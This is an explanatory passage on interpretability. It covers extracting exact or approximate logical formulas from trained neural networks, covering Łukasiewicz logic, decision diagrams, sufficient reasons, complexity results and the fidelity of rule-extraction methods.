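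Merrill and Sabharwal's direction is more useful for interpreting a trained model because it guarantees that a formula exists for that model. But the formula describes calculations on the input text, and the theorem doesn't give the formula's parts familiar names. Leitgeb's theorem is similarly limited, since it establishes which laws conditionals obey across a whole class of networks, but not which conditionals are true of one trained network.

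### Testing formulas on trained networks

To find out about one network, researchers have to test particular formulas on it. Giordano, Theseider Dupré and colleagues did this with networks they had trained to recognise basic emotions from facial muscle movements. Psychologists already have names for these movements, so the input neurons had meaningful labels. The researchers could then test whether, for example, typical happy faces have raised lip corners. As before, faces were ranked as more typical the more they activated the "happy" output.

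Their model-checking method answers such questions only for a given collection of faces. Their second method works out what the network's weighted conditionals entail, and it can cover combinations of movements that no photograph in the collection shows.

The encoding map is fairly safe here because it concerns only inputs and outputs. For the same reason, the conditionals can't show what the hidden neurons do, but they can still be useful. If "typical happy faces have raised lip corners" turned out false, a developer would have good reason to look for a fault in the network or its training data.

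Researchers have obtained stronger guarantees for graph networks that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "Ana is Ben's mother". The formulas here are rules in Datalog, a simple logical language. An example is "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z". A rule is sound for a network if, for any set of input facts, the network predicts everything the rule derives from them.

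Tena Cucala and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, designed graph networks for which adding facts can never remove a prediction. They proved that one pass through such a network is equivalent to applying a set of Datalog rules once, and showed how to extract those rules after training. The theorem covers every network in the class, and the extracted rules show what a particular trained network infers. However, the restriction prevents these networks from handling exceptions, such as predicting that a bird can fly but withdrawing the prediction when the fact that it is a penguin is added.

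*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris et al., 2024) studies a popular kind of graph network without this restriction. Morris and colleagues trained these networks on standard tests of knowledge-graph completion and developed a way to verify that a rule is unsound. No Datalog rule was sound for the networks, even though their accuracy was often high or nearly perfect. Two changes to the training method produced some sound rules, but the networks that learned more of them tended to be less accurate.

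Despite their high accuracy, these networks had not learned rules such as the one about grandparents, at least if a rule must hold without exception. That standard is demanding because soundness covers every possible set of facts, so one bizarre family tree is enough to refute a rule that works for all real families. Morris and colleagues' result therefore leaves weaker logical readings of these networks open. For example, a nonmonotonic conditional such as "a parent's parent is normally a grandparent" might still be true of the same network.

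## What does an exact logical description of a network cost?

The exact formulas of McCulloch and Pitts work only for neurons that are either on or off. Neurons that can be partly on need formulas with truth values between true and false. Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, provides them. A statement can have any value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), and the connectives are simple arithmetic:

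| Formula | Truth value |
|---|---|
| not x | 1 − x |
| x or y | min(1, x + y) |
| x and y | max(0, x + y − 1) |

If every atom is 0 or 1, these rules agree with ordinary logic. Values in between can give unintuitive results. Two half-true statements joined by "and" are completely false, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Repeating an atom can also change the truth value. If "has an income" is true to degree 0.3, then "has an income or has an income" is true to degree 0.6.

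### ReLU networks and McNaughton's theorem

A ReLU neuron leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. This is all a network needs to compute the connectives. For "or", the calculation is

min(1, x + y) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

If x is 0.3 and y is 0.4, the neuron receives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and outputs 0.3, so the result is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.6, the neuron receives 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 and outputs 0, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. "And" is simpler because it is ReLU(x + y − 1). A network can evaluate any formula of the logic by chaining such neurons.

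The converse depends on Robert McNaughton's 1951 theorem that a function with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 has a Łukasiewicz formula exactly when it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with whole-number coefficients. With a single input, the graph of such a function is an unbroken line of straight segments with whole-number slopes. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks with whole-number weights compute exactly these functions, provided their inputs and outputs stay between 0 and 1. Every such network therefore has an exact formula.

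Training almost never produces whole-number weights. Zhang and Bölcskei handle fractions by adding a "divide by n" operation to the logic, and arbitrary real weights by adding multiplication by a constant. The formulas remain exact, but they now contain numbers such as 0.7071 as well as "and", "or" and "not".

### Extracting a formula from a neuron

Zhang and Bölcskei also give a procedure for finding the formula. They first replace each ReLU neuron with clipped neurons, whose output can't go above 1. If a neuron's sum can reach 2.5, for example, three clipped neurons replace it, and their outputs add up to the original output. They then write a formula for each clipped neuron and combine these formulas by substitution, as McCulloch and Pitts did.

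The bank's loan neuron shows how the middle step works. Let clip(t) be t limited to the range from 0 to 1. For yes/no inputs, the neuron is the same as clip(income + job + no default − 1). The procedure removes one unit of weight at a time, using the rule

clip(f) = (clip(f − x) or x) and clip(f − x + 1)

Removing "income" leaves two smaller neurons, clip(job + no default − 1) and clip(job + no default). By definition, these are "job and no default" and "job or no default". The result is

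((job and no default) or income) and (job or no default)

This formula mentions atoms five times, one fewer than the bank's original, and unlike the original it is also exact for inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose "income" is true to degree 0.6, "job" to 0.9 and "no default" to 0.2. The clipped neuron and the new formula both give 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.7. The original formula, with its three alternatives, gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. Two formulas can therefore give the same results for all eight yes/no applicants but different results for applicants in between.

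The length of an extracted formula depends on both the function and how the network computes it. Zhang and Bölcskei demonstrate this with a function whose graph is a single tooth, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. Its formula is "(x or x) and not (x and x)", in which x appears four times. Feeding the output back through the same small network doubles the number of teeth. After five rounds, a deep network built this way yields a formula in which x appears 4^5 = 1,024 times. A network with one hidden layer can compute the same zigzag, but the length of its formula grows like 2^(2^(s+1)), where s is the number of rounds. For five rounds, that expression is 2^64, or about 18 quintillion.

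In a further test, they generated random formulas with between 4 and 14 mentions of a single atom and built deep networks from them. The procedure recovered formulas of almost the same length as the originals. This is good evidence that it can find a short formula in a network built from one. Trained networks aren't built from short formulas, so the test gives little reason to expect short formulas from them.

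A long formula may still have a shorter equivalent. In the 1930s, Claude Shannon showed how engineers could simplify switching circuits by rewriting them as Boolean formulas. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, do the same for ReLU networks. They proved that two networks compute the same function exactly when the axioms of the logic can turn one network's formula into the other's in finitely many steps. The theorem excludes certain degenerate networks. One of their examples is a network with the formula

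(x and y) or ((not x and y) and (x and not y))

The second alternative contains both "x" and "not x", so it is always 0. Deleting it leaves "x and y", which shows that one branch of the network is unnecessary. The theorem guarantees that such a derivation exists whenever two networks are equivalent, but the derivation may be long or slow to find.

### At least 10 of 20

Simplification can't always help, because some functions have no short formula of the required form. Suppose a neuron has 20 yes/no inputs with equal weights and fires when at least 10 are on. In disjunctive normal form, its formula needs 184,756 alternatives, one for each way of choosing 10 inputs from 20.

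No shorter list of alternatives would work. Suppose one alternative were true for two different groups of exactly 10 inputs. It could require only the inputs shared by both groups to be on, and there are at most nine of those. It would then also be true when only the shared inputs were on, although the neuron wouldn't fire. So each group of 10 needs its own alternative, and atoms appear 1,847,560 times in the full formula. Zhang and Bölcskei's rule allows nested brackets and gives a shorter formula for this neuron, but atoms still appear in it 352,715 times.

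In English, "at least 10 of 20" describes the neuron completely. The formulas are long because "and", "or" and "not" don't include a counting operator, and a logic that had one would make the description short. But that only works because the weights are equal. If the 20 weights all differ, people may have no exact description shorter than the original neuron's weights and threshold.

### Names for the hidden neurons

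Formulas also grow because of copying. If a hidden neuron feeds 50 neurons in the next layer, substitution puts its whole formula into each of theirs, and this repeats at every layer. *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) avoids this by giving each neuron's output a name. Its description consists of one short formula per neuron, plus formulas that link the names. The paper also rescales each hidden neuron by its largest possible output, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 without extra neurons.

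An earlier method by Preto and Finger divided the possible inputs into regions on which the network is linear. Each hidden neuron can be active or inactive, so a network with five hidden layers of seven neurons has up to 2^35, or about 34 billion, combinations to consider. The size of their new description grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They tested the new method on random, untrained networks with ten hidden layers of up to 50 neurons each. Producing the description took no more than five seconds on average, even for the largest networks, which had 500 neurons.

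The drawback of the shorter formulas is that they contain names such as "the output of neuron 312", so they follow the network's wiring neuron by neuron. Replacing each name with what it stands for brings back the long formula. Preto and Finger accept that people may not be able to interpret large formulas. They see a more immediate use in formal verification, which means proving that a network has some property for every possible input.

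Preto and Finger, in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, explain how to express two such properties. One is reachability, or whether any input can push the output up to a given value. The other is robustness. For example, a bank might require that if its network scores an applicant at least 0.9, changing each input by up to 0.05 never takes the score below 0.5, the cut-off for approval. They express this with two copies of the network's description, one for the original applicant and one for the altered one, and ask whether the second score must be at least 0.5.

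Deciding whether a Łukasiewicz formula can be completely true is NP-complete, which means a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. So although Preto and Finger's method produces the description with little computation, reasoning with that description can still take a lot.

### Training a network to be a formula

Researchers can train a network whose neurons are already logical connectives, instead of translating an ordinary one. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) pushes every weight towards −1, 0 or 1 during training and then rounds it. A clipped neuron with these weights computes "and" or "or", with "not" applied to inputs with negative weights, if the constant added to its sum has the right value.

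The loan neuron fails this test. With three weights of 1, a constant of −2 gives "and" and 0 gives "or", but the loan neuron's constant is −1. Leandro's procedure splits such neurons into pairs of connectives and keeps the closest match. For the loan neuron, one possible result is "(income and job) or no default", which would wrongly approve an applicant with a clean record but no income and no job. Rounding the weights therefore does not guarantee an exact formula.

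Leandro tried three training methods on six standard datasets, with ten trials each. Only one formula was exact without such approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots, and is "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where the atoms stand for a particular shape and a particular colour. It classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly. Although the formula describes the network exactly, it omits part of the rule that the problem's designers used, a second alternative for robots with a green jacket and a sword. This omission accounts for all 12 errors in the 432 test cases, though Leandro attributes them to noise in the data.

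The formula that looks most useful predicts heart disease from five of the 22 available inputs. It predicts disease when a patient fits neither of two healthy profiles. One profile is low blood pressure, little change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise, and no narrowed major vessels. The other is a high maximum heart rate, no narrowed major vessels, and not having the "asymptomatic" type of chest pain. Leandro reports 85.0% accuracy for this formula, but the results table lists 60.0% for the same training method in all ten trials, so either the 85.0% comes from a separate run or one of the figures is wrong.

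Average results were much worse than these examples suggest. Mean accuracy ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on the dataset and the method. On five of the six datasets, the method that produced the heart formula ended up giving every case the same answer. Another method recovered one short formula from its own truth table in only one of ten trials, and a second in five of ten. Leandro made that method more reliable with connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. On the heart data, these connections raised the number of trials that reached whole-number weights from none to nine. But at present, this approach's readable formulas come with a serious loss of accuracy.

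### Decision diagrams for handwritten digits

An exact description can also be compact without being a formula that people would read. An ordered binary decision diagram is a flowchart that checks one yes/no input at a time, always in the same order. Paths merge when the remaining decision is the same. For the loan neuron, the diagram could check income and then whether the applicant has a job. Applicants with exactly one of the two reach the same check for a clean record, so the diagram needs only four checks. For the "at least 10 of 20" neuron, 110 checks are enough because the diagram only has to track how many inputs are on and how many are off.

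In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) use this idea to translate whole networks. If a neuron has whole-number weights, the size of its diagram is at most roughly the number of inputs times the total size of the weights and threshold. Arbitrary weights can make the diagram exponentially larger, but rounding them can reduce its size. In one test, single neurons with 256 inputs and weights rounded to two digits were still 98.6% accurate at telling images of 0 and 1 apart. At five digits of precision, all ten attempts to build a diagram ran out of memory.

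To translate a network, they connect the circuits for its neurons the same way the neurons are connected, then convert the result into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a more compact kind of diagram whose branches can test whole formulas as well as single inputs. They trained small networks on 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits and replaced the smooth neurons with on/off ones after training. A network that told 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy became an SDD with 5,900 nodes. That is too large for a person to read easily, but a computer can answer many questions about the SDD in time proportional to its size.

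For example, a computer can use an SDD to count how many of the 2^256 possible images the network would call a 1. It can also find pixels that never affect the answer, or that can only ever push it in one direction. Shi and colleagues also measured robustness, which they defined as the smallest number of pixels that someone has to flip to change the answer. They compared two networks with the same design, trained to tell 1 from 2:

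| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 pixels | 3.62 pixels |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 pixels | 2.61 pixels |
| Most robust image | 27 pixels | 13 pixels |

The networks differ by little more than one percentage point in accuracy, but the first is over three times as robust across all possible images. Ordinary testing would have missed most of this difference in robustness. But the SDD's measure of robustness makes both networks look safer than they are, because nearly all possible images are random speckle. Both are easier to fool on real digits, and for some test images the second network changes its answer when a single pixel is flipped.

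### Sufficient reasons

The rejected borrower has no use for a diagram with thousands of nodes and only needs the reason for one decision. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of input features that, held fixed, guarantees the network's output whatever the other features are. "Minimal" means that the guarantee fails if any feature is left out. An applicant with an income, a job and a clean record has three sufficient reasons for getting the bank's loan:

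- income and job
- income and no default
- job and no default

No single feature is enough for approval, and all three together aren't minimal, because two are enough. An applicant with an income, a job and a past default has only the first reason for approval. Refusals can have sufficient reasons too, such as "no job and a past default" for the bank's rejected applicant.

A program can find a sufficient reason without translating the network into a readable formula. It needs a solver, which searches for inputs that meet given conditions or proves that there are none. For the applicant who meets every condition, the search goes as follows:

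1. The program starts with all three features and tries dropping "income". It asks the solver for an applicant with a job and a clean record whom the neuron would refuse. There is none, so "income" can go.
2. It tries dropping "job" and asks for an applicant with a clean record whom the neuron would refuse. The solver finds one with no income and no job, so "job" has to stay.
3. It tries dropping "no default" and asks for an applicant with a job whom the neuron would refuse. The solver finds one with no income and a past default, so "no default" stays too.

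The result is "job and no default". One pass through the features is enough, because if the program can't drop a feature without losing the guarantee, it still can't after dropping others. If the program had tried to drop "no default" first, it would have found "income and job" instead.

This takes one question per feature, so an image with 256 pixels needs 256 questions, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs more than 50,000. Each question can be hard to answer. Shi and colleagues note that solver-based methods can handle larger networks than SDDs, because they don't require a compact description that can answer every question. But they can't do the counting that an SDD makes easy.

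### How hard is it to find a reason?

Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare models by how hard it is for a computer to answer particular questions about them. If a question falls into an easier complexity class for one kind of model than for another, they count the first kind as more interpretable for that question. For models with yes/no inputs, the comparison comes out like this:

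| Question | Single neuron | Decision tree | Layered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features give a "yes"? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. No known method is fast in every case for any of the other problems, and the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder than the NP-complete one.

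For the first row, the program checks a single neuron by setting every free input to its least helpful value and testing whether the sum still reaches the threshold. It checks a decision tree by following every branch that the fixed features allow and testing whether they all end in the same decision. Neither shortcut works for a layered network, because an input can help one hidden neuron and hinder another. Although one counterexample is enough to refute a supposed reason, confirming it requires ruling out every possible counterexample.

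Finding the smallest reason is harder for a tree than for a neuron. With a neuron, the program can fix the most influential inputs first and stop once the remaining inputs can't change the decision. With a tree, it has to fix features that block every path to the opposite decision. Choosing as few as possible is like choosing the smallest group of people that includes a member of every committee, a well-known hard problem. Counting, however, is easy for a tree and hard for a neuron with large, varied weights.

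The layered network is never easier than the other two, which gives some support to the common view that networks are less interpretable. But the table covers worst cases, and a solver may handle a particular network quickly. The table also measures how much work a computer must do to find an answer, which may have little to do with how easily a person can understand that answer.

Another weakness of decision trees is that the path to a decision, which people often treat as its explanation, can include unnecessary conditions. Suppose the bank turns its loan rule into a tree that asks first about past defaults and, if the applicant has one, then about income and then about a job. Someone with a past default, an income and a job gets the loan, and the path is "past default, income, job". The first condition is unnecessary because "income and job" already guarantees approval. Anyone who read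 the path as an explanation might conclude that the default had helped.

### What the guarantee covers

Shi and colleagues found sufficient reasons for two images that their digit network had classified correctly. The reason for the 0 was three white pixels. If they stay white, the network will classify the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. The reason for the 1 was two white pixels in the centre and three black patches to the sides.

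These reasons are short and certainly true, but they mainly reveal a fault in the network. Shi and colleagues kept the three pixels and filled in the rest of the picture to look like a 1. The network still classified it as a 0, as the guarantee required. The same method also made it classify a picture that looked like a 0 as a 1. They conclude that the network hasn't learned the conceptual difference between the digits and relies on pixels that happened to separate them in the training images.

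The guarantee covers every possible combination of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur, so a reason can be longer than people need. If everyone with a job also has an income, "job" is enough to guarantee a loan for any real applicant. The exact definition still requires a second feature because it must cover an imaginary applicant who has a job but no income. Some methods instead look for features that make the same decision highly likely, under some assumption about realistic inputs. Their explanations can be shorter, but they don't rule out exceptions.

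A single decision may also have many sufficient reasons. When all 20 inputs of the "at least 10 of 20" neuron are on, any 10 of them form a sufficient reason, so there are 184,756. The definition doesn't rank them, and choosing the shortest doesn't help because they are all the same length. A program that drops features in a fixed order picks one arbitrarily.

This lets an organisation mislead people with true explanations. Suppose the bank's third input were "lives in a favoured postcode" instead of "no default". It could tell an applicant who meets all three conditions that "income and job" guaranteed the loan. That would be correct, but it would hide the neuron's use of postcodes. For an applicant with an income, a favoured postcode and no job, the only sufficient reason would include the postcode. To detect this, a regulator would need to see the reasons for many applicants or check whether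 the postcode can ever change the decision. Shi and colleagues could check this for every pixel in their digit network, but only because they had already translated the whole network.

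## How well do rules match the networks that learned them?

An exact description of a trained network is usually too long for people to read. Researchers who want something shorter can extract approximate rules after training, or design the network so that its weights translate easily into rules. In both cases they need to know how well the rules match the network. The usual measure is fidelity:

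fidelity = inputs on which rules and network give the same output / all inputs tested

Accuracy, by contrast, compares outputs with the correct answers. Rules that copy a network's mistakes therefore gain fidelity and lose accuracy.

Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. The rule "has a job" matches the bank's loan neuron for six of the eight possible kinds of applicant, so its fidelity is 75% if all eight are equally common. If nine in ten real applicants have an income, a job and a clean record, the same rule's fidelity is at least 90%.

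### Working from the weights or from the outputs

In 1995, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle classified rule extraction methods by whether they look inside the network. Decompositional methods work out rules for individual neurons from their weights and then combine those rules. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches.

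Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's 1993 "M of N" method is decompositional. It groups each neuron's similar weights, replaces them with their average, and drops groups too small to affect the result. It then writes rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". Suppose the loan neuron has weights of 0.9 for income, 1.3 for a job and 1.1 for no default, with a threshold of 1.9. The method replaces all three weights with their average, 1.1. One input doesn't reach the threshold, but two add up to 2.2, so the rule is "at least 2 of 3".

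Averaging can also introduce errors. With a threshold of 2.1, the original neuron would refuse an applicant with an income and a clean record but no job, because 0.9 + 1.1 is 2.0. The averaged weights give the same applicant 2.2, so the rule would approve the loan. Towell and Shavlik adjusted the thresholds after averaging, but with three equal weights every pair of inputs has the same total, so no threshold can accept one pair and reject another.

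TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, is a pedagogical method that builds a decision tree from the network's outputs. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples left after each question, so it has little evidence for choosing later questions. TREPAN generates extra examples that fit the answers so far and runs the network on them. It then chooses the question, possibly an "M of N" question, that best separates the network's outputs. It extends the tree first where this is likely to improve fidelity most, and stops at a size limit.

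TREPAN works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. But its tree may produce the same answers as the network by a different process, which is part of Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations.

### NeuroLogic

A recent eclectic method comes from Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*. It has five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the network, usually a late one. For each neuron and each class, find the activity threshold that best separates examples of that class from the rest.
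2. Keep the neurons that separate each class best. Each becomes an atom that is true when the neuron's activity reaches its threshold.
3. Record which of these atoms are true for each training example in the class. Each distinct pattern becomes one alternative in a DNF formula.
4. Use a decision-tree program to shorten the formula.
5. Replace each atom with a condition on the network's inputs, which another program learns from examples.

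The method ignores how active a neuron is beyond its threshold, and both the shortening and the final translation can add errors. But it doesn't require writing rules for every layer and substituting them into one another.

Geng and colleagues compared it with three other methods. C5.0 learns a decision tree directly from the network's outputs, while ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN also use its hidden layers. The table shows the results for telescope readings, which the network sorted into gamma rays and background particles, and for two types of breast tumour.

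| Method | Telescope: accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Tumours: accuracy | Fidelity | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 82.8% | 85.4% | 57.8 | 87.9% | 89.3% | 12.8 |
| ECLAIRE | 84.6% | 87.4% | 392.2 | 88.9% | 89.4% | 30.0 |
| CGXPLAIN | 84.4% | 91.5% | 7.4 | 89.4% | 89.1% | 5.2 |
| NeuroLogic | 84.6% | 90.8% | 6.0 | 90.7% | 92.0% | 3.6 |

On the telescope data, six rules imitate the network better than 392 do, so larger rule sets aren't necessarily more faithful. NeuroLogic's rules are also short, averaging 3.6 conditions on the telescope data and 2.7 on the tumour data. The lengths for the other methods are less reliable. ECLAIRE's average on the telescope data is over 1,500 conditions per rule, but a rule that sets limits on ten features needs at most twenty, so this figure may be a total for the whole rule set.

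An artificial problem shows why it can help to use a network's hidden neurons when extracting rules. The correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of two numbers is above 0.5, and eight other numbers are irrelevant. Neither of the two numbers is informative alone, so C5.0, which looks for one useful question at a time, could not find a good first question. It produced a single rule with 53% fidelity. The hidden neurons had already combined the two numbers, and the methods that used those neurons reached at least 90% fidelity.

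### Rules with 95% fidelity

Suppose a bank's network checks 10,000 loan applications for identity fraud and flags 400 of them. The bank extracts rules from the network and compares their results:

| | Rules flag it | Rules don't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Network flags it | 100 | 300 |
| Network doesn't flag it | 200 | 9,400 |

The rules and the network agree on 9,500 applications, so fidelity is 95%. But the rules miss 300 of the 400 applications that the network flagged, so the bank couldn't use them to tell those applicants why it suspected them. A rule that never flagged anyone would have a higher fidelity, 96%. The bank would learn much more by measuring agreement separately for flagged and unflagged applications.

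The tumour data may have the same problem. Only 8.7% of the tumours are the rarer type, so a rule that always predicted the common type would be right about 91.3% of the time. None of the four methods reached that accuracy on average. Their rules may still identify some of the rare tumours, but overall accuracy and fidelity can't show whether they do.

Testing a rule on only one class can mislead too. Geng and colleagues extracted the rule "nose and ears and legs" for English springer spaniels from an image classifier, and it fitted all 892 pictures of the breed that they counted. But other dogs also have noses, ears and legs, so checking whether the rule matches the classifier would require testing it on pictures of them as well.

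### Rules that do better than the network

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) extracts rules by imitating evolution. The program keeps a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it agrees with a small neural network. It combines and randomly alters the better ones for 200 generations. In some runs it also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. When several rules apply to a patient, each adds points to a diagnosis, and the diagnosis with the most points wins.

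They tested the method on three tables of medical data. For the results below, they trained the network on patients whose measurements fell in the middle 80% of the data, then tested the network and the rules on similar patients and on unusual ones.

| Data | Similar patients: network | Rules | Unusual patients: network | Rules | Conditions in rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% | 1.5 |
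| Heart disease | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 7.0 |
| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 5.8 |

The percentages are accuracies. Without the preference for short rules, the same method produced 39 to 132 conditions on average, with similar accuracy. Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that explainability doesn't have to reduce performance. They suggest that short rules capture general principles and leave out noise.

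On unusual breast cancer patients, the rules are 16.6 percentage points more accurate than the network. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the rules in place of the network, but it is a problem if the rules are meant to explain the network. A difference in accuracy can come only from cases where the two give different answers, so the rules must disagree with the network on at least 16.6% of these patients. Their fidelity there is at most 83.4%, even though the program selected them for agreeing with the network.

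The rules' advantage on unusual patients isn't consistent either. When the network trained on the middle 95% of the breast cancer data, it was 98.7% accurate on the remaining patients, compared with 93.0% for the short rules.

Kodavanti and colleagues also tried extracting rules without the original patient data, by running the network on randomly generated patients and evolving rules to match its outputs. On heart disease, the rules' accuracy on ordinary patients fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. They think the network performs poorly in regions where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced its errors. If so, the rules became worse at diagnosis partly because they matched the network more fully.

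### Networks that come with formulas

Designing the network for readability avoids some of these difficulties. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes networks whose neurons are logical operators from networks that are only pushed towards logical behaviour during training. Some methods for the second kind round each neuron's inputs and outputs to 0 or 1, list them in a truth table and convert the table into DNF.

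Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, use a similar method. The inputs must be named concepts, such as "stroke" or "high age", and training encourages the network to rely on few of them. After training, a program runs the network on examples, rounds the values and joins the cases with a positive output into a formula. Ciravegna and colleagues describe three versions:

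- The ψ network allows each neuron only a few inputs, so every neuron gets its own formula.
- The μ network removes unimportant inputs from the network as a whole.
- The ReLU network keeps all its connections, and the program picks the important inputs separately for each example.

A related design by Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, makes concepts compete. For each class, the network adds up the sizes of the weights leaving each concept and turns the totals into shares that sum to 1. Training then minimises

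prediction error + λ × entropy of the shares

Entropy is highest when all concepts have equal shares and zero when one concept has the entire share. A larger λ therefore pushes the network to concentrate on fewer concepts. The formula includes only concepts with at least half the share of the most important concept.

This design was about as accurate as an ordinary network. It scored 92.95% on identifying bird species, compared with 93.10%, and 79.05% on predicting whether intensive care patients would survive, compared with 77.81%. The fidelity of its formulas, meaning how often they gave the same prediction as the network, was 99.9% for the birds but only 79.1% for the patients.

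Such differences arise partly because concepts with smaller shares still affect the network after they disappear from the formula. Rounding also causes them, as in Barbiero and colleagues' example of two inputs, (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), which both round to (0, 1). A neuron that switches on when its inputs add up to at least 1 would respond only to the second, but any formula based on the rounded values has to treat them alike.

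### Reading rules directly from weights

The Transparent Explainable Logic Layer (TELL) aims to avoid this mismatch by deriving formulas from its weights. AIhub's *TELL* (2025), an article by Alessio Ragno, one of its designers, argues that the formulas of Logic Explained Networks come from a separate step after training and may not match the model. TELL assumes yes/no inputs and weights that are never negative, so switching on another input can't lower the output.

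In Ragno's example, the weights are 5, 2 and 2, with a constant of −2.5, and the output counts as true when the total is positive. The procedure used on the loan neuron gives the rule "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)". TELL speeds up this procedure by sorting the weights from largest to smallest, which lets the program skip many combinations.

For one layer with yes/no inputs, the rule exactly describes whether the output is above 0.5. Combining the rules for several layers can still give a wrong result, because each layer passes on a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. With only x₂ on, the total is −0.5 and the output is about 0.38, which the rule treats as false. Suppose a second layer receives two such outputs, each with weight 1, and has a constant of −0.7. Its rule would be "either input is enough", which gives false here because both inputs count as false. But the two outputs add up to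 about 0.76, which is more than 0.7, so the neuron's actual output would be above 0.5.

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses neurons that represent "and" and "or" from the start. During training, each weight lies between −1 and 1. In an "and" neuron, a weight of 1 means a condition is required, −1 means its opposite is required, and 0 means the condition doesn't matter. Values in between are degrees of belief. If a required condition has weight 0.8 and is absent, the neuron multiplies its output by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

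Perreault and colleagues give an example of a neuron with weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". These weights are hard to interpret, but rounding them to 1, −1 and 0 gives "a ball that is not green". Rounding also changes the neuron's output. For a green ball that is not heavy, the output is (1 − 0.65) × (1 − 0.15), or about 0.30, before rounding and 0 after.

A program rounds the weights one at a time. For each one, it tries 0 and either 1 or −1, and keeps the value that gives the smaller error on the training data. It then retrains the cut-offs for numerical inputs and deletes weights that don't help. The resulting rules may not be the best possible, because early choices limit later ones.

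Unlike the formulas from Logic Explained Networks, these rules don't have to imitate an earlier model. People would use the rounded network, so its measured accuracy includes any loss of accuracy from rounding. Rewriting the rules as plain "if" statements is still approximate, because numerical cut-offs are gradual and each rule has a probability. In a test on kidney disease, a network kept 11 rules, although four were enough to classify all 400 patients correctly. The extra rules helped bring its outputs closer to 0 or 1.

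One of the four rules predicts chronic kidney disease for anyone with diabetes. It matches its network and fits all the patients in the dataset, but it would be bad medical advice because many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. Perreault and colleagues warn that the dataset is small and present the rules as suggestions for further research.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

The tests of Logic Explained Networks allow a fairly direct comparison because every method received the same named concepts. Length is the number of terms in the formula, and the rule list comes from a method called Bayesian Rule Lists.

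| Method | Intensive care: accuracy | Fidelity | Length | Birds: accuracy | Fidelity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.5% | 100% | 66.6 | 81.6% | 100% | 45.9 |
| Rule list | 76.4% | 100% | 57.7 | 90.8% | 100% | 8.9 |
| ψ network | 77.2% | 51.6% | 20.6 | 91.9% | 77.3% | 16.0 |
| μ network | 80.0% | 88.4% | 15.8 | 92.2% | 95.2% | 14.7 |
| ReLU network | 80.1% | 75.6% | 39.5 | 92.3% | 89.3% | 60.6 |

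The tree and the rule list have perfect fidelity because their predictions come directly from their rules. On the bird data, the rule list is only 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the best network, and its formulas are the shortest in the table. Its main drawback is that it took more than a day to learn. The decision tree loses over ten points, perhaps partly because Ciravegna and colleagues limited it to five levels to keep its rules short.

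Having a formula for every neuron doesn't guarantee that the final formula describes the whole network faithfully. Ciravegna and colleagues rate the ψ network the most interpretable of their three designs because each of its neurons has a formula. But on intensive care data, its final formula agrees with the network a surprisingly low 51.6% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. The μ network has no formulas for individual neurons, yet its final formulas are shorter and match the network more closely.

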